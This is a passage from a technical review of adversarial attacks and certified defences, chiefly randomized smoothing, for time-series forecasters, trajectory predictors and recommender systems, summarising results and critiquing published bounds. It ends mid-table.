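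### Attacks through other series

Some forecasting models predict several series together, because one may help to predict another. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can use these links to change the forecast for a series without altering its own history. For example, someone who wants to distort the forecast of one share price could trade in other shares, which would be harder to detect.

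Their main target was a DeepVAR model, a relative of DeepAR, that forecast ten series at once. On electricity data, they attacked the forecast for one customer by altering the records of others, changing each value by up to half the largest past reading. Altering one other customer's records raised the quantile loss, which measures error across the whole forecast distribution, from 0.285 to 0.341. Altering five raised it to 0.577. A version of the attack that picked the series at random, with probabilities tuned to do the most damage, altered about five on average and raised the loss from 0.291 to 0.914. An attack computed on a single-series model did only a third as much harm when used against DeepVAR, so the attacker needs some knowledge of how the model links the series.

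Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to this setting by adding noise to all the series. Their theorem limits the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of the clean and attacked forecasts to √m·d/σ, where m is the number of series and d is the Euclidean length of the whole attack. It applies to attacks of any size and needs no condition on the tails, but it does not limit how far the forecast values move. A gap of 0.05 could mean that 5% of the forecast's probability has shifted from 100 to 101, or from 100 to 10,000.

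The published bound is also looser than necessary. Total variation distance bounds the same gap by roughly 0.4d/σ for small attacks, regardless of the number of series. With ten series, the published bound is vacuous once d exceeds 0.32σ, while the total variation bound at d = 0.32σ is only 0.13. The last step of the published proof wrongly counts the noise of a single time step instead of the whole history, but the theorem is still true because the total variation bound implies it.

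Neither bound covers the attacks in the experiments. The defender used relative noise of σ = 0.1, while an attacker who changes all 96 readings of one series by the maximum moves the input by at least 49σ. Smoothing added little to noisy training. When the attacker altered all nine other electricity series, the loss was 0.828 without a defence, 0.841 with noisy training and 0.833 with both noisy training and smoothing. Training the forecaster against a second network that learns to generate attacks reduced the loss to 0.750 on electricity and from 0.464 to 0.197 on traffic, but this defence has no certificate.

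### Foundation models for time series

Since about 2023, developers have trained large forecasters on huge collections of series from many fields. These time-series foundation models can forecast a new series without further training. How they produce forecasts matters for certificates. Chronos converts values into tokens and samples sequences of tokens to form a distribution, as *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) describes. It therefore takes its own earlier predictions as input, as DeepAR does. Moirai predicts all future steps at once, so errors can't spread by being fed back as input. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) reports a trend towards models that output quantiles, which are the quantities that W₁ compares.

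Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six time-series foundation models on eight datasets in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* Google's TimesFM, one of the most accurate on clean data, was the most vulnerable. When the attacker knew the model's parameters, its error rose by 15 to 49 times the clean error, depending on the dataset. Attackers could also steer forecasts towards a chosen result, such as a reversed trend or a gradual drift. This was easier than changing only a short part of the forecast.

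The gradient-based attack did little damage to another model, TimeMoE. A random search that only queried the model did more damage on all eight datasets. An attacker who knows the parameters can also run that search, so the gradient-based results reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's internal switching between subnetworks disrupts the gradients.

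Longer histories improved clean forecasts but gave the attacker more to alter. With half the readings open to attack, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. These tests limit the change to each reading, so quadrupling the number of readings doubles the maximum Euclidean size of the overall change. The size of the attacks is otherwise hard to judge because the limit on each reading, as published, is proportional to the variance of the series, not its standard deviation. The limit therefore depends on the units unless the series are standardised first.

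*TS-Fault* (2026) reports a similar pattern with simulated faults instead of attacks. Among 21 forecasters, the three foundation models had the best clean accuracy and the worst results on every robustness measure, while older recurrent networks were among the most robust. Relative measures exaggerate this contrast because the same added error is a larger fraction of a smaller clean error.

Recent defences try to detect attacked inputs. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, split a history into shorter ones, for example by taking every third reading, and compare the resulting forecasts. Forecasts from a clean history usually agree, whereas an attack tuned to the full history affects the shorter ones differently. In the main tests on three foundation models and three energy datasets, the detector missed at most 8.7% of attacks and rejected at most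 7.2% of clean inputs. Ma and colleagues argue that random choices in the splitting protect the detector against attackers who know the method. They tested this with an attack that changed only 40% of the readings and did not try to make the forecasts from the shorter histories agree, so the test gives little evidence about attackers who do.

A detector that rejects an input leaves the operator without a forecast. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore repair rejected histories, using a similar clean period from the same customer as a guide. Their detector had an F1-score above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack, and the repair removed up to 83% of the error that the attack had added to the input. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most, within the 16 milliseconds that an industry standard allows for some control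 messages. They chose not to use smoothing, partly because its guarantees may not cover attacks that exploit timing.

Neither defence guarantees a limit on how much an attack can change the forecast, and Zhang and colleagues leave certified robustness to future work. Smoothing could provide such a guarantee even for a closed commercial model, but running the model repeatedly would be expensive. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 queries to TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster. At 100 noisy copies per forecast, that plan would cover about three smoothed forecasts a day.

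## Certified bounds on numerical and trajectory predictions

Many systems act on a single predicted number rather than a whole distribution. A self-driving car, for example, may need to predict where a pedestrian will be in five seconds. Predicting a number, called regression, is harder to certify than classification because the number may have no upper or lower limit. The smoothing proof limits how much an attack can change the probability of an event. This is enough to certify a vote between classes, but an average also depends on how large the outputs are.

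Suppose a base model returns 10 million on one in a million noisy copies of an input and 0 on the rest. The average is 10. An attack of length σ/5 could raise the probability of the extreme output to 2.6 in a million, and the average to 26. A larger extreme output would move the average further, so the probabilities alone don't limit how much an attack can change the average.

If the outputs always lie between l and u, the average g can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual argument then keeps the average under an attack of length d between

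l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± d/σ).

The same attack could move an average of 50, on a scale from 0 to 100, anywhere between 42 and 58. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, point out that this bound does not depend on how closely the noisy outputs agree. It is the same whether they all lie between 49 and 51 or half are 0 and half are 100.

### Median smoothing

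Chiang and colleagues use the median of the noisy outputs instead of the average. As in the certificate for anomaly detectors, an attack of length d can move the median only as far as the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) quantiles of the clean input's noisy outputs.

Suppose a model predicts how far a pedestrian will walk, σ is 0.2 metres, and the attacker can shift the recorded past positions by a total Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 metres. Then d/σ = 0.5, and the two quantiles are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If 31% of the noisy predictions are below 5.8 metres and 69% are below 6.3, the median under attack must lie between 5.8 and 6.3 metres. Increasing the predictions that are already above 6.3 metres would not change the bound.

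The proof reduces the numerical prediction to a yes-or-no question, which is whether a noisy prediction is at most 6.3 metres. Before the attack, the answer is yes with probability 0.69. By the half-space argument, the attack cannot lower this probability below Φ(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. At least half of the noisy predictions are therefore still at most 6.3 metres, so their median is too. The same reasoning gives the lower limit.

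In practice, the defender has to estimate the percentiles from samples, so Chiang and colleagues move each limit outwards to a more extreme sampled value. They use the binomial formula to choose a value that lies beyond the true percentile with 99.999% confidence.

The method was developed for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in pictures, and it takes a separate median for each box coordinate. A denoiser removes much of the added noise from each copy before detection, so the detector needs no retraining. The certificate still applies because the denoiser counts as part of the base model.

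On a standard set of photographs, smoothing with the denoiser reduced average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 48.7% to 32.0%. The guaranteed average precision for changes up to 0.36 was 4.2%. Smoothing without the denoiser gave an average precision of 9.5% and a guaranteed value of 0.4%. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so the true worst case may be much better than the guarantee, although a stronger attack might have done more damage.

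### Defining an acceptable output

Another approach lets the user choose which outputs are valid and the minimum probability P of a valid output. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2025) defines robustness this way and calculates how large an attack can be before the probability falls below P. If a single noisy prediction is valid with probability p, the half-space argument shows that this probability stays at or above P for attacks of size up to σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)). With p = 0.99, P = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.52.

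Extreme outputs can distort an average of many noisy predictions, so Rekavandi and colleagues give only an asymptotic result for averages of unbounded outputs. They give a separate certificate for bounded outputs. A related method, α-smoothing, discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest outputs before averaging the rest.

For example, if the method discards 12 outputs at each end of a sample of 30, the average is guaranteed to be valid whenever at most 12 of the 30 are invalid. Suppose each output is valid with probability 0.9, and an attack of size σ/2 lowers this to 0.78. The trimmed average still has about a 99% probability of being valid. For an ordinary average, the argument requires all 30 outputs to be valid, which has a probability of less than 0.1%.

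Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object that these methods centre the valid range on the true value or the base model's output, even though the user deploys the smoothed model. Their certificate, like median smoothing, limits how far the smoothed prediction can move from its value on the clean input.

Their bound uses the variance C of the noisy outputs and the gradient G, the rate at which the smoothed prediction changes in its steepest direction. For an attack of length d, the prediction moves by at most

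√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(d²/σ²) − 1 − d²/σ²) + dG.

A steady slope of G contributes σ²G² to the variance, so only the rest can come from abrupt changes elsewhere. If σ = 0.5, C = 1 and d = 0.25, the variance alone limits the movement to 0.53. Knowing that G = 0.4 lowers the limit to 0.28. Zhang and Frank derive the formula by finding the worst base function with the observed statistics, much as one finds the worst classifier with the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

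The formula doesn't require a bounded range, but it needs a reliable upper limit on the variance. In the example with one extreme output in a million, the variance is 100 million. A sample of 10,000 copies would miss the extreme output 99% of the time, and the estimated variance would then be zero. When outputs are unbounded, no finite sample can rule out a rare extreme output that makes the true variance much larger than the estimate. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that their confidence limits are asymptotic, so the limits are not guaranteed to hold for any given number of samples.

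Zhang and Frank's main tests used a tighter version for outputs in a known range. For a network estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, with an allowed change of 10 degrees, the average certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing. For estimates of a person's age from a photograph, with an allowed change of six years, the corresponding radii were 2.15 and 0.82. These results are not strictly comparable, because the setting of 0.9 used for both methods is the probability of an acceptable output in α-smoothing but the confidence in the certificate in Zhang and Frank's method. In a separate test on 100 digits, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius for two of them, in one case at 39% of the radius. Zhang and Frank attribute both failures to estimation error.

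### Boxes around a predicted path

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues applied smoothing to models that predict where pedestrians will walk. Each model takes a person's last nine positions and predicts the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. The certificate holds for changes to the recorded history with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.1 metres, or about 3 centimetres per position if the change is spread evenly.

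Bahari and colleagues compared averages with medians. To bound the average, they ran each model on its training data, recorded the lowest and highest value of every output coordinate, and clipped later predictions to that range. Clipping makes the bound valid but distorts the prediction if somebody walks further than anyone in the training data. The median needs no such range and gave considerably smaller bounds.

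The certified result is a box around the predicted position at each time step. The table shows median smoothing results for three models on Trajnet++, a benchmark of pedestrian recordings. The final error is the distance between the predicted and true positions after 4.8 seconds. The first two error columns are measured without an attack, and the last two are calculated from the certified boxes.

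| Model | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Largest final error within the bounds | Scenes with another person inside the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 57% |

Smoothing reduced these models' accuracy only slightly, but the certified boxes were large. EqMotion's predicted path collided with another person's true path in 10.6% of scenes, and its certified boxes contained another person in 57%. More noise shrinks the boxes but increases the error. Over noise levels from 0.08 to 0.4 metres, EqMotion could reach a box half-diagonal of 0.77 metres, with a final error of 1.21 metres.

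A denoiser helped, as it did with object detectors. Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, a standard signal-processing method, which reduced noise from 0.24 to 0.16 metres. At a final error of 1.3 metres, the filter reduced the half-diagonal from 0.96 to 0.65 metres.

These boxes are probably too small to support a strict guarantee. The published code takes the percentiles from 100 noisy copies without allowing for sampling error. With σ = 0.2, it would use the 69th sorted value as the upper limit. For 99.9% confidence, the limit would have to be the 84th value, or the 88th if the confidence applies to all 48 limits on the 12 positions together. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, using the 88th value more than doubles the distance from the median to the limit. With 1,000 copies, the 75th percentile would be enough.

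The main results also assume that the attacker alters only one person's history, although the models use neighbours' histories too. Adding noise to everyone's history extended the guarantee to all the histories and increased EqMotion's half-diagonal from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

### Several possible futures

A pedestrian at a kerb may cross or wait, so many models predict several paths. The 2024 version of the method takes 20 predictions for each noisy copy, keeps the one closest to the true future path, and smooths the predictions it keeps. The half-diagonal of the resulting box fell from 0.99 to 0.51 metres, and the final error fell from 1.13 to 0.39. But a car cannot calculate this box, because identifying the closest prediction requires the true future path.

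In the 2025 revision, Bahari and colleagues remove this obstacle by certifying every predicted path. They use the true future only to choose which result to report, so a car could use the whole set of boxes. This works best if the model lists its paths in a consistent order. If crossing comes first for one noisy copy and third for another, the medians mix different behaviours. The revision also replaces the Wiener filter with a diffusion model trained to remove noise from paths.

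In a test on part of the benchmark, an attack raised the final error of the original EqMotion from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. For the smoothed model, Bahari and colleagues calculated a certified worst case of 1.87 metres. A stronger attack might raise the original model's error above 1.73 metres.

### TrajRS and the true future

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify that predictions stay within a safety threshold of the path the pedestrian took. In one version, a noisy copy of the input passes if the best of 20 predicted paths is within the threshold. In the other, all predicted paths must be within it. If the probability of passing is at least p, more than half of the noisy copies still pass after any attack smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

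The best-path version was tested on 500 examples from each of two datasets, ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, with 10,000 noisy copies per example. On ETH/UCY, the noise level σ ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 metres and the threshold was 2 metres. On the drone videos, σ ranged from 1 to 10 pixels and the threshold was 50 pixels. The share of examples certified declined gradually as the radius grew, then dropped sharply near 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify.

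The effect of smoothing on accuracy depended on the model. On ETH/UCY, smoothing reduced the average error of the best path for the diffusion-based model MID from 0.27 to about 0.21 metres. For MemoNet, which uses stored examples of past movements, the error rose from 0.21 to between 0.23 and 0.59 metres. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvements come from how they group the noisy predictions into 20 clusters.

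A threshold of 2 metres is large compared with these errors. It applies to the average over the path, so an error that grows steadily could reach 3.7 metres at the last step. Near a kerb, that distance could separate a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the middle of a lane.

In the all-paths version, "all" means at least 99% of the predicted paths, estimated from 1,000 draws per noisy copy. The published results cover one pedestrian from each dataset. With σ = 0.3 metres, two of the four models reached a radius of 0.73 metres at every threshold from 2 to 5 metres, close to the maximum the sample size allows. The other two had no certificate at a threshold of 2 metres, and had radii of 0.17 and 0.25 metres at a threshold of 3 metres. On the drone video, MID's radius rose from 4.4 pixels at a threshold of 40 to 7.3 at 60.

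The theorem guarantees less than the definitions require. The definitions let the attacker change each person's history by up to r, but the theorem's radius covers the combined change to all histories. For a pedestrian with three neighbours, a radius of 0.73 metres covers only about 0.37 metres per person. The theorem also applies to the share of noisy copies that pass, not to the single path the algorithm returns.

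The TrajRS radius can be calculated only once the true future trajectory is known, because each pass or fail depends on it. An image classifier's radius can be calculated without the correct label, which is needed only to measure certified accuracy. TrajRS can therefore help a manufacturer compare models on recorded scenes, but it can't be used in a moving car to check whether the current prediction is trustworthy.

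### Measured robustness on vehicle paths

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested smoothing on predictions of vehicle trajectories but did not calculate certificates. They used recordings of traffic at German roundabouts and of left turns in a driving simulator. Their attacks changed a vehicle's past movements only in ways that a real vehicle could perform.

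They averaged predictions over 20 noisy copies and compared two kinds of noise. One shifts the recorded positions. The other changes the vehicle's controls, such as acceleration, and recalculates the positions, so the noisy paths remain drivable. The table gives average errors in metres on the roundabout data, with σ = 0.25 metres or an equivalent level of control noise.

| Model and smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1.0 m |
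|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, position noise | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, control noise | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++, control noise, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, none | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT, control noise | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Smoothing greatly reduced the damage from attacks on Trajectron++, but even in the best cases it about tripled the error without an attack. It reduced ADAPT's error both with and without an attack. Control noise of 1.0 metre without matching training raised Trajectron++'s error under the smaller attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. On the simulator data, under the largest attack, smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s error from 2.06 metres to 2.02 at best, while control noise reduced ADAPT's from 2.95 to 1.43.

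### What a planner could use while driving

A car receives only the recorded history, which may be wrong. Bahari and colleagues calculate a box from this history. If the error is at most 0.1 metres in total and the calculation uses proper confidence limits, the box contains the prediction that the smoothed model would have made from the true history. With 100 noisy copies, the calculation took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, fast enough to update the prediction every 0.4 seconds.

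A single box is less useful when a person has two likely options. If half of the noisy predictions show a pedestrian crossing and half show them waiting, the 31st and 69th percentiles fall in different groups, so the box covers both outcomes and all the road between them. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups similar predictions and calculates a trimmed average for each group. The smoothed model outputs one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to the size of its group.

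The method uses one set of noisy copies of the input to form the groups and draw a box for each. A fresh set gives confidence limits on the share of predictions in each group and box. From these limits, Figueiredo and colleagues derive a minimum probability that the smoothed prediction falls in one of the boxes after any attack up to a chosen size. Each box covers the whole predicted path, and the calculation does not use the true future path. The certificate requires the boundaries between groups to stay fixed as the input changes, but a car that recalculates them from an altered history may get different groups.

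In a test on 200 left turns from the driving simulator, the car went if the model gave a probability above 95% that the other vehicle would wait. Both vehicles went in 2.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for ordinary averaging and 16.5% for α-smoothing. These rates are measured, not certified. A car that never went would have a rate of zero, so comparing the methods also requires knowing how often each allowed the car to go.

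In a simulated flight through obstacles, a quadrotor crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the clustered method, 36 with the original controller and 41 with α-smoothing. α-smoothing averaged the routes on either side of an obstacle and so steered towards it. The certificate covers each control decision separately, so a guarantee for the whole flight would need the methods for certifying successive decisions.

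TrajRS could be adapted for a car by replacing the true future with a reference path. The car would choose this path from one set of noisy predictions, then use a fresh set to estimate how many predictions stay within the threshold. The same formula would give a radius within which most noisy predictions stay near the reference path.

These live bounds protect the prediction against errors in the recorded history, but the pedestrian may still do something the model did not predict. Bahari and colleagues contrast their certificate with conformal prediction, which aims to cover the true outcome. A planner could combine the two. Suppose 95% of the smoothed model's final predictions on unaltered histories are within 2.5 metres of the truth. The prediction from the true history lies in the certified box, so in those 95% of cases the pedestrian ends up within 2.5 metres of some point in the box.

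If the box has a half-diagonal of 0.77 metres, this region extends about 3.3 metres from its centre, roughly the width of a traffic lane. A person who can move at up to 2.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 12 metres of their starting point after 4.8 seconds. The combined region is much smaller, but its 95% rate is an average over situations like those in the calibration data, and the rate could be far lower for a child running after a ball.

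## Recommender systems with fake users or altered histories

Some trajectory models take the paths of neighbouring people as input, so one person's record can change the prediction for another. Recommender systems are designed to work this way. The platform keeps a rating matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds the user's rating of the item, or zero if there is none. A recommender trained on this matrix predicts the missing ratings and shows each user the N unrated items with the highest predicted ratings.

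One common recommendation method uses similarities between items. Suppose that six buyers of book A also bought B, and two bought C. A shop that only counts joint purchases will show B to the next buyer of A. If someone opens five accounts and buys A and C with each, C leads B by seven to six, and later buyers of A see C first. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) recounts that in 2002 Amazon found an unrelated book appearing beside a Christian classic because of a similar deception. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) reports that common nearest-neighbour algorithms, which rely on similarities, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while certain linear algorithms are relatively robust.

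### Two different attacks

Adding fake accounts, which adds rows to the rating matrix, is a poisoning attack. Altering the history that a recommender reads for a real user, for example by clicking on items from that person's account, is an evasion attack. Histories also contain errors that no attacker caused, and *RobustExplain* (2026) lists accidental clicks and shared accounts among the causes.

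In their survey *Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) cover only changes to training data. They explain that most research concerns training because many recommenders cannot use new information about a person until the platform updates the model. They also note that researchers usually assume attackers have little power to alter a real user's history. In line with this assumption, the main certificates cover fake users.

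### Voting among random groups of users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies recommendations by training many models, each on the rows of a group of s randomly chosen users. Each model recommends N′ items to every user in its group and nothing to anyone else. For a given user, the item probability p_i is the share of all possible groups whose model recommends item i to that user. PORE shows the user the N items with the highest probabilities. Most of the experiments use N′ = 1 and N = 10.

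The smaller test dataset, MovieLens-100k, contains about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. With s = 200, each user belongs to 21.2% of the groups (200/943), so no item probability can exceed 0.212.

A fake user can influence only the groups that contain it. After one fake user joins, 78.8% of the possible groups still consist entirely of genuine users. The models trained on these groups are the same ones that PORE could have trained without the attack, so their votes give every item 0.788 times its original share of the total vote.

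The attacker may control all the other models, but only those whose group also contains the user in question can vote on that user's list. These make up 4.5% of all groups. In the worst case, they all vote for a rival item j and none votes for item i. Item i therefore stays ahead of j if 0.788p_i > 0.788p_j + 0.045, which is the same as

p_i > p_j + 0.057.

For n genuine and e fake users, let q be the share of groups with no fake user. The added term is then

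Δ = s/((n + e)q) − s/n.

As with randomised smoothing, the proof needs no knowledge of how the base model works. The table gives Δ for MovieLens-100k.

| Group size s | Highest possible item probability | Δ, 1 fake user | Δ, 2 fake users | Δ, 3 fake users | Δ, 10 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.212 | 0.057 | 0.129 | 0.219 | 2.03 |

Halving the group size halves the highest possible item probability but reduces Δ for one fake user to less than a quarter of its value. Smaller groups therefore tolerate more fake users, although each model learns from less data. Δ can exceed 1 because the formula divides by the share of clean groups, which is only 9% for ten fake users and s = 200.

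### Competition for places in the list

PORE's theorem guarantees that at least r of the N recommended items belong to a chosen set. The set can be the items the system would have recommended to the user without an attack, or the items the user is known to like.

If an attack leaves fewer than r items from the chosen set in the list, the list must contain at least N − r + 1 other items, each with at least as many votes as the r-th strongest item in the set. If every model recommends only one item, the attacker has to divide the extra votes among all these other items.

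For example, suppose that 2% of all models recommend film A to a user, and that its ten strongest rivals get 1% each. To remove A from a list of ten, the attacker must raise all ten rivals to at least A's level. On the scale used for Δ, one fake user can raise the rivals' combined total from 0.10 to 0.157. At least one rival then has no more than 0.0157, so A stays on the list. With two fake users, the total could reach 0.229, or 0.0229 per rival, and the guarantee no longer holds.

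The full condition uses the lower of two limits. The first is the highest possible score of a single rival, p_j + Δ. The second is the average for a group of c rivals, (P + N′Δ)/c, where P is the sum of their item probabilities before the attack. The algorithm tries different group sizes c and finds the largest r for which the condition holds.

Jia and colleagues compared PORE with ordinary bagging, an earlier certified defence for classifiers. Bagging also trains models on random subsets of the data and takes a vote, but its proof compares labels one at a time. In the example, film A's item probability would have to exceed each rival's by 0.057, which is impossible because it is only 0.02. At s = 200, the probabilities of all items add up to at most 0.212 when each model recommends one item, so at most three items could have such a lead over all the others, and no item could have the required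 lead against three fake users.

PORE gave much better guarantees than bagging on both main datasets. On MovieLens-10M, bagging gave no guarantee even against one fake user.

Sharing the votes among rivals also protects against only a limited number of fake users. Protecting at least one place in a list of ten requires the best item's probability to exceed Δ/10. On MovieLens-100k with s = 200, this is impossible with more than ten fake users, even if every model that can vote recommends the same film. With s = 100, the limit is 21 fake users, about 2% of the number of genuine users.

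### Certified precision and recall

Precision is the share of recommended items that the user likes, and recall is the share of liked items that are recommended. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues set aside a quarter of each user's ratings and treated those items as the ones the user likes. Certified precision and recall replace the number of liked items recommended with r, the number guaranteed under any attack within the budget. If r is 3 for a user with ten recommendations and 26 liked items, certified precision is 0.30 and certified recall is 0.12.

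The researchers average these values over genuine users. They need the set-aside ratings only to measure quality. A platform doesn't need to know what a user will like later to certify how many items would stay in that user's current list.

Training on every possible group of users is infeasible, so PORE samples T groups and computes Clopper-Pearson bounds on the item probabilities. A Bonferroni correction then makes the guarantees valid for all users at once. With 943 users and 1,682 films, PORE divides an overall failure probability of 0.001 by the product of the two, so each bound is allowed a failure probability of less than one in a billion.

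This correction has little effect when T is large. If 5,000 of 100,000 models recommend a film, the corrected lower limit on its probability is about 0.046, compared with 0.048 for a single estimate at 0.001. With 50 of 1,000 models, the corrected limit would be below 0.02.

### Results on film ratings

Jia and colleagues used two base algorithms, item-based recommendation and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which learns to rank the items a user has chosen above the others. Without an attack, voting among smaller models was about as accurate as one model trained on all the data. For these results, each group contained 300 users on MovieLens-100k and 1,000 of the 6,040 users on MovieLens-1M.

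| Algorithm | Precision, 100k | Recall, 100k | Precision, 1M | Recall, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based, one model | 0.331 | 0.176 | 0.270 | 0.104 |
| Item-based, PORE | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.263 | 0.104 |
| BPR, one model | 0.350 | 0.182 | 0.324 | 0.118 |
| BPR, PORE | 0.352 | 0.173 | 0.363 | 0.119 |

The two algorithms also had similar certified results, except that BPR had higher certified precision on MovieLens-1M. Larger groups gave better guarantees against very few fake users, but they fell faster as the number of fake users grew. Letting each model recommend more items had the same effect, since it gave the attacker more votes to distribute.

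In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), Lai, Zhu and colleagues reran PORE on MovieLens-100k and compared it with their own certificate, which assumes that each fake user rates at most ten items. They used item-based models and recommendation lists of ten items, and held out 15% of the ratings for testing.

| Fake users | Certified precision, PORE | Certified precision, Lai and colleagues | Certified recall, PORE | Certified recall, Lai and colleagues |
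|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Without an attack, PORE's list of ten recommendations contains an average of two films that the user likes. PORE guarantees an average of only 0.6 such films against three fake users, and 0.15 against ten. Ten accounts are about 1% of the users, and a determined attacker could easily create more.

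The guarantee also requires a lot of computation. In the main experiments, PORE trains 100,000 models. At s = 200, they process 20 million user records in total, about 21,000 times as many as one model trained on the full matrix. The models can be trained in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations without a certificate. On MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 models on 5,000 users each, so each user received votes from about 70 of them.

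Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, presented a recommender as provably resistant to manipulation years before Jia and colleagues described PORE as the first framework for provably robust recommenders. Resnick and Sami's approach limits how much each rater can influence the predictions, rather than certifying places in a user's list. According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, they later showed that any recommender robust against n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater.

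### Limiting the ratings of each fake user

PORE lets every fake user rate the whole catalogue. On MovieLens-100k, a fake user who did this would add 1,682 ratings, while a genuine user has rated 106 films on average. A platform could easily detect such an account, so a certificate that covers it may be too conservative.

Lai and colleagues use random deletion to take advantage of a limit on ratings. Their method removes all of a user's ratings with probability p_n and each remaining rating with probability p_e, then trains a model on what is left. A fake user with τ ratings disappears completely with probability

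p_n + (1 − p_n)p_e^τ.

If both probabilities are 0.9 and τ is 10, the chance that a fake user disappears is 0.935, compared with 0.90 for an account with unlimited ratings. The chance that ten fake users all disappear rises from 0.35 to 0.51. But these settings keep only 1% of the genuine ratings. If p_e is 0.5 instead, the limit of ten ratings makes almost no difference.

The new method's certified precision was 45% higher than PORE's against three fake users and 20% higher against ten. Some of this advantage comes from assuming a weaker attacker. An attacker can avoid the limit by spreading the same ratings over more accounts, but each extra account then counts as a fake user.

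### Promoting one item

An attacker promoting a product needs only one place in each recommendation list. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of ten recommendations stay the same, the tenth could be that product. Jia and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as covering untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall quality. They do not bound how many genuine users could see a promoted item, and leave that to future work.

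Their inequality gives such a limit, though they do not include the calculation. If the last item in a user's list leads the promoted item by more than Δ, every item in the list stays ahead of it, so the promoted item cannot enter. The number of users for whom this condition fails is an upper limit on how many could see the promotion.

However, the settings would have to change. With one vote per model and s = 200, protection is impossible because the tenth item's probability can be at most 0.021, below the Δ of 0.057 for one fake user. At s = 50, that probability can reach 0.0053 and Δ falls to 0.0029, so protection becomes possible if the votes are spread fairly evenly over the ten items.

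### Existing fake accounts and retraining

PORE starts from a clean matrix and certifies what would happen if fake users joined. A real platform's data may already contain fake users, and the platform does not know which rows are theirs. The argument can be reversed for this case by supposing that at most one of the 943 rows is fake. At s = 200, only 4.5% of the groups contain both that row and a given genuine user. If two items' probabilities differ by more than 0.045 on the received data, their order would be the same without the fake row.

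The budget e counts every fake account in the matrix when training starts, including those from earlier months. An attacker who adds one a week would exceed the limit of ten in the eleventh week, unless the platform removed some of them. With ten times as many genuine users and the same group size, the limit rises to about 110 fake users. But each genuine user then belongs to only 2% of the groups, so estimating the votes requires more models.

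PORE assumes that an attack leaves genuine ratings unchanged, so its certificate covers only a single training run on a fixed set of genuine ratings. People rate what they see, so a successful attack can change the genuine ratings used when the system is next retrained.

PORE also gives no protection if someone alters a user's own record. Every model that votes on that user's list has the record in its group, so the attacker could influence every vote.

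### Sequential recommenders

A sequential recommender predicts the next item from a person's ordered history, such as the last 50 songs they played. Many of these recommenders use the recurrent networks and transformers described earlier.

In *FINEST*, Oh and colleagues (2024) measured how much these models' recommendations change when a few training records change. They trained each model twice from the same initial parameters, once on the original data and once after altering 0.1% of the interactions. They then compared the two top-ten lists for each test history using Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten that share four items have a similarity of 0.25.

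The largest dataset contained 1.3 million song plays from the music service LastFM, so the change removed about 1,300 plays. Oh and colleagues chose which plays to delete either at random or with CASPER, a method that looks for the interactions with the most influence on later ones. They tested an LSTM and two transformer-based recommenders, TiSASRec and BERT4Rec.

| Model | Random deletions, original | Random deletions, FINEST | CASPER deletions, original | CASPER deletions, FINEST |
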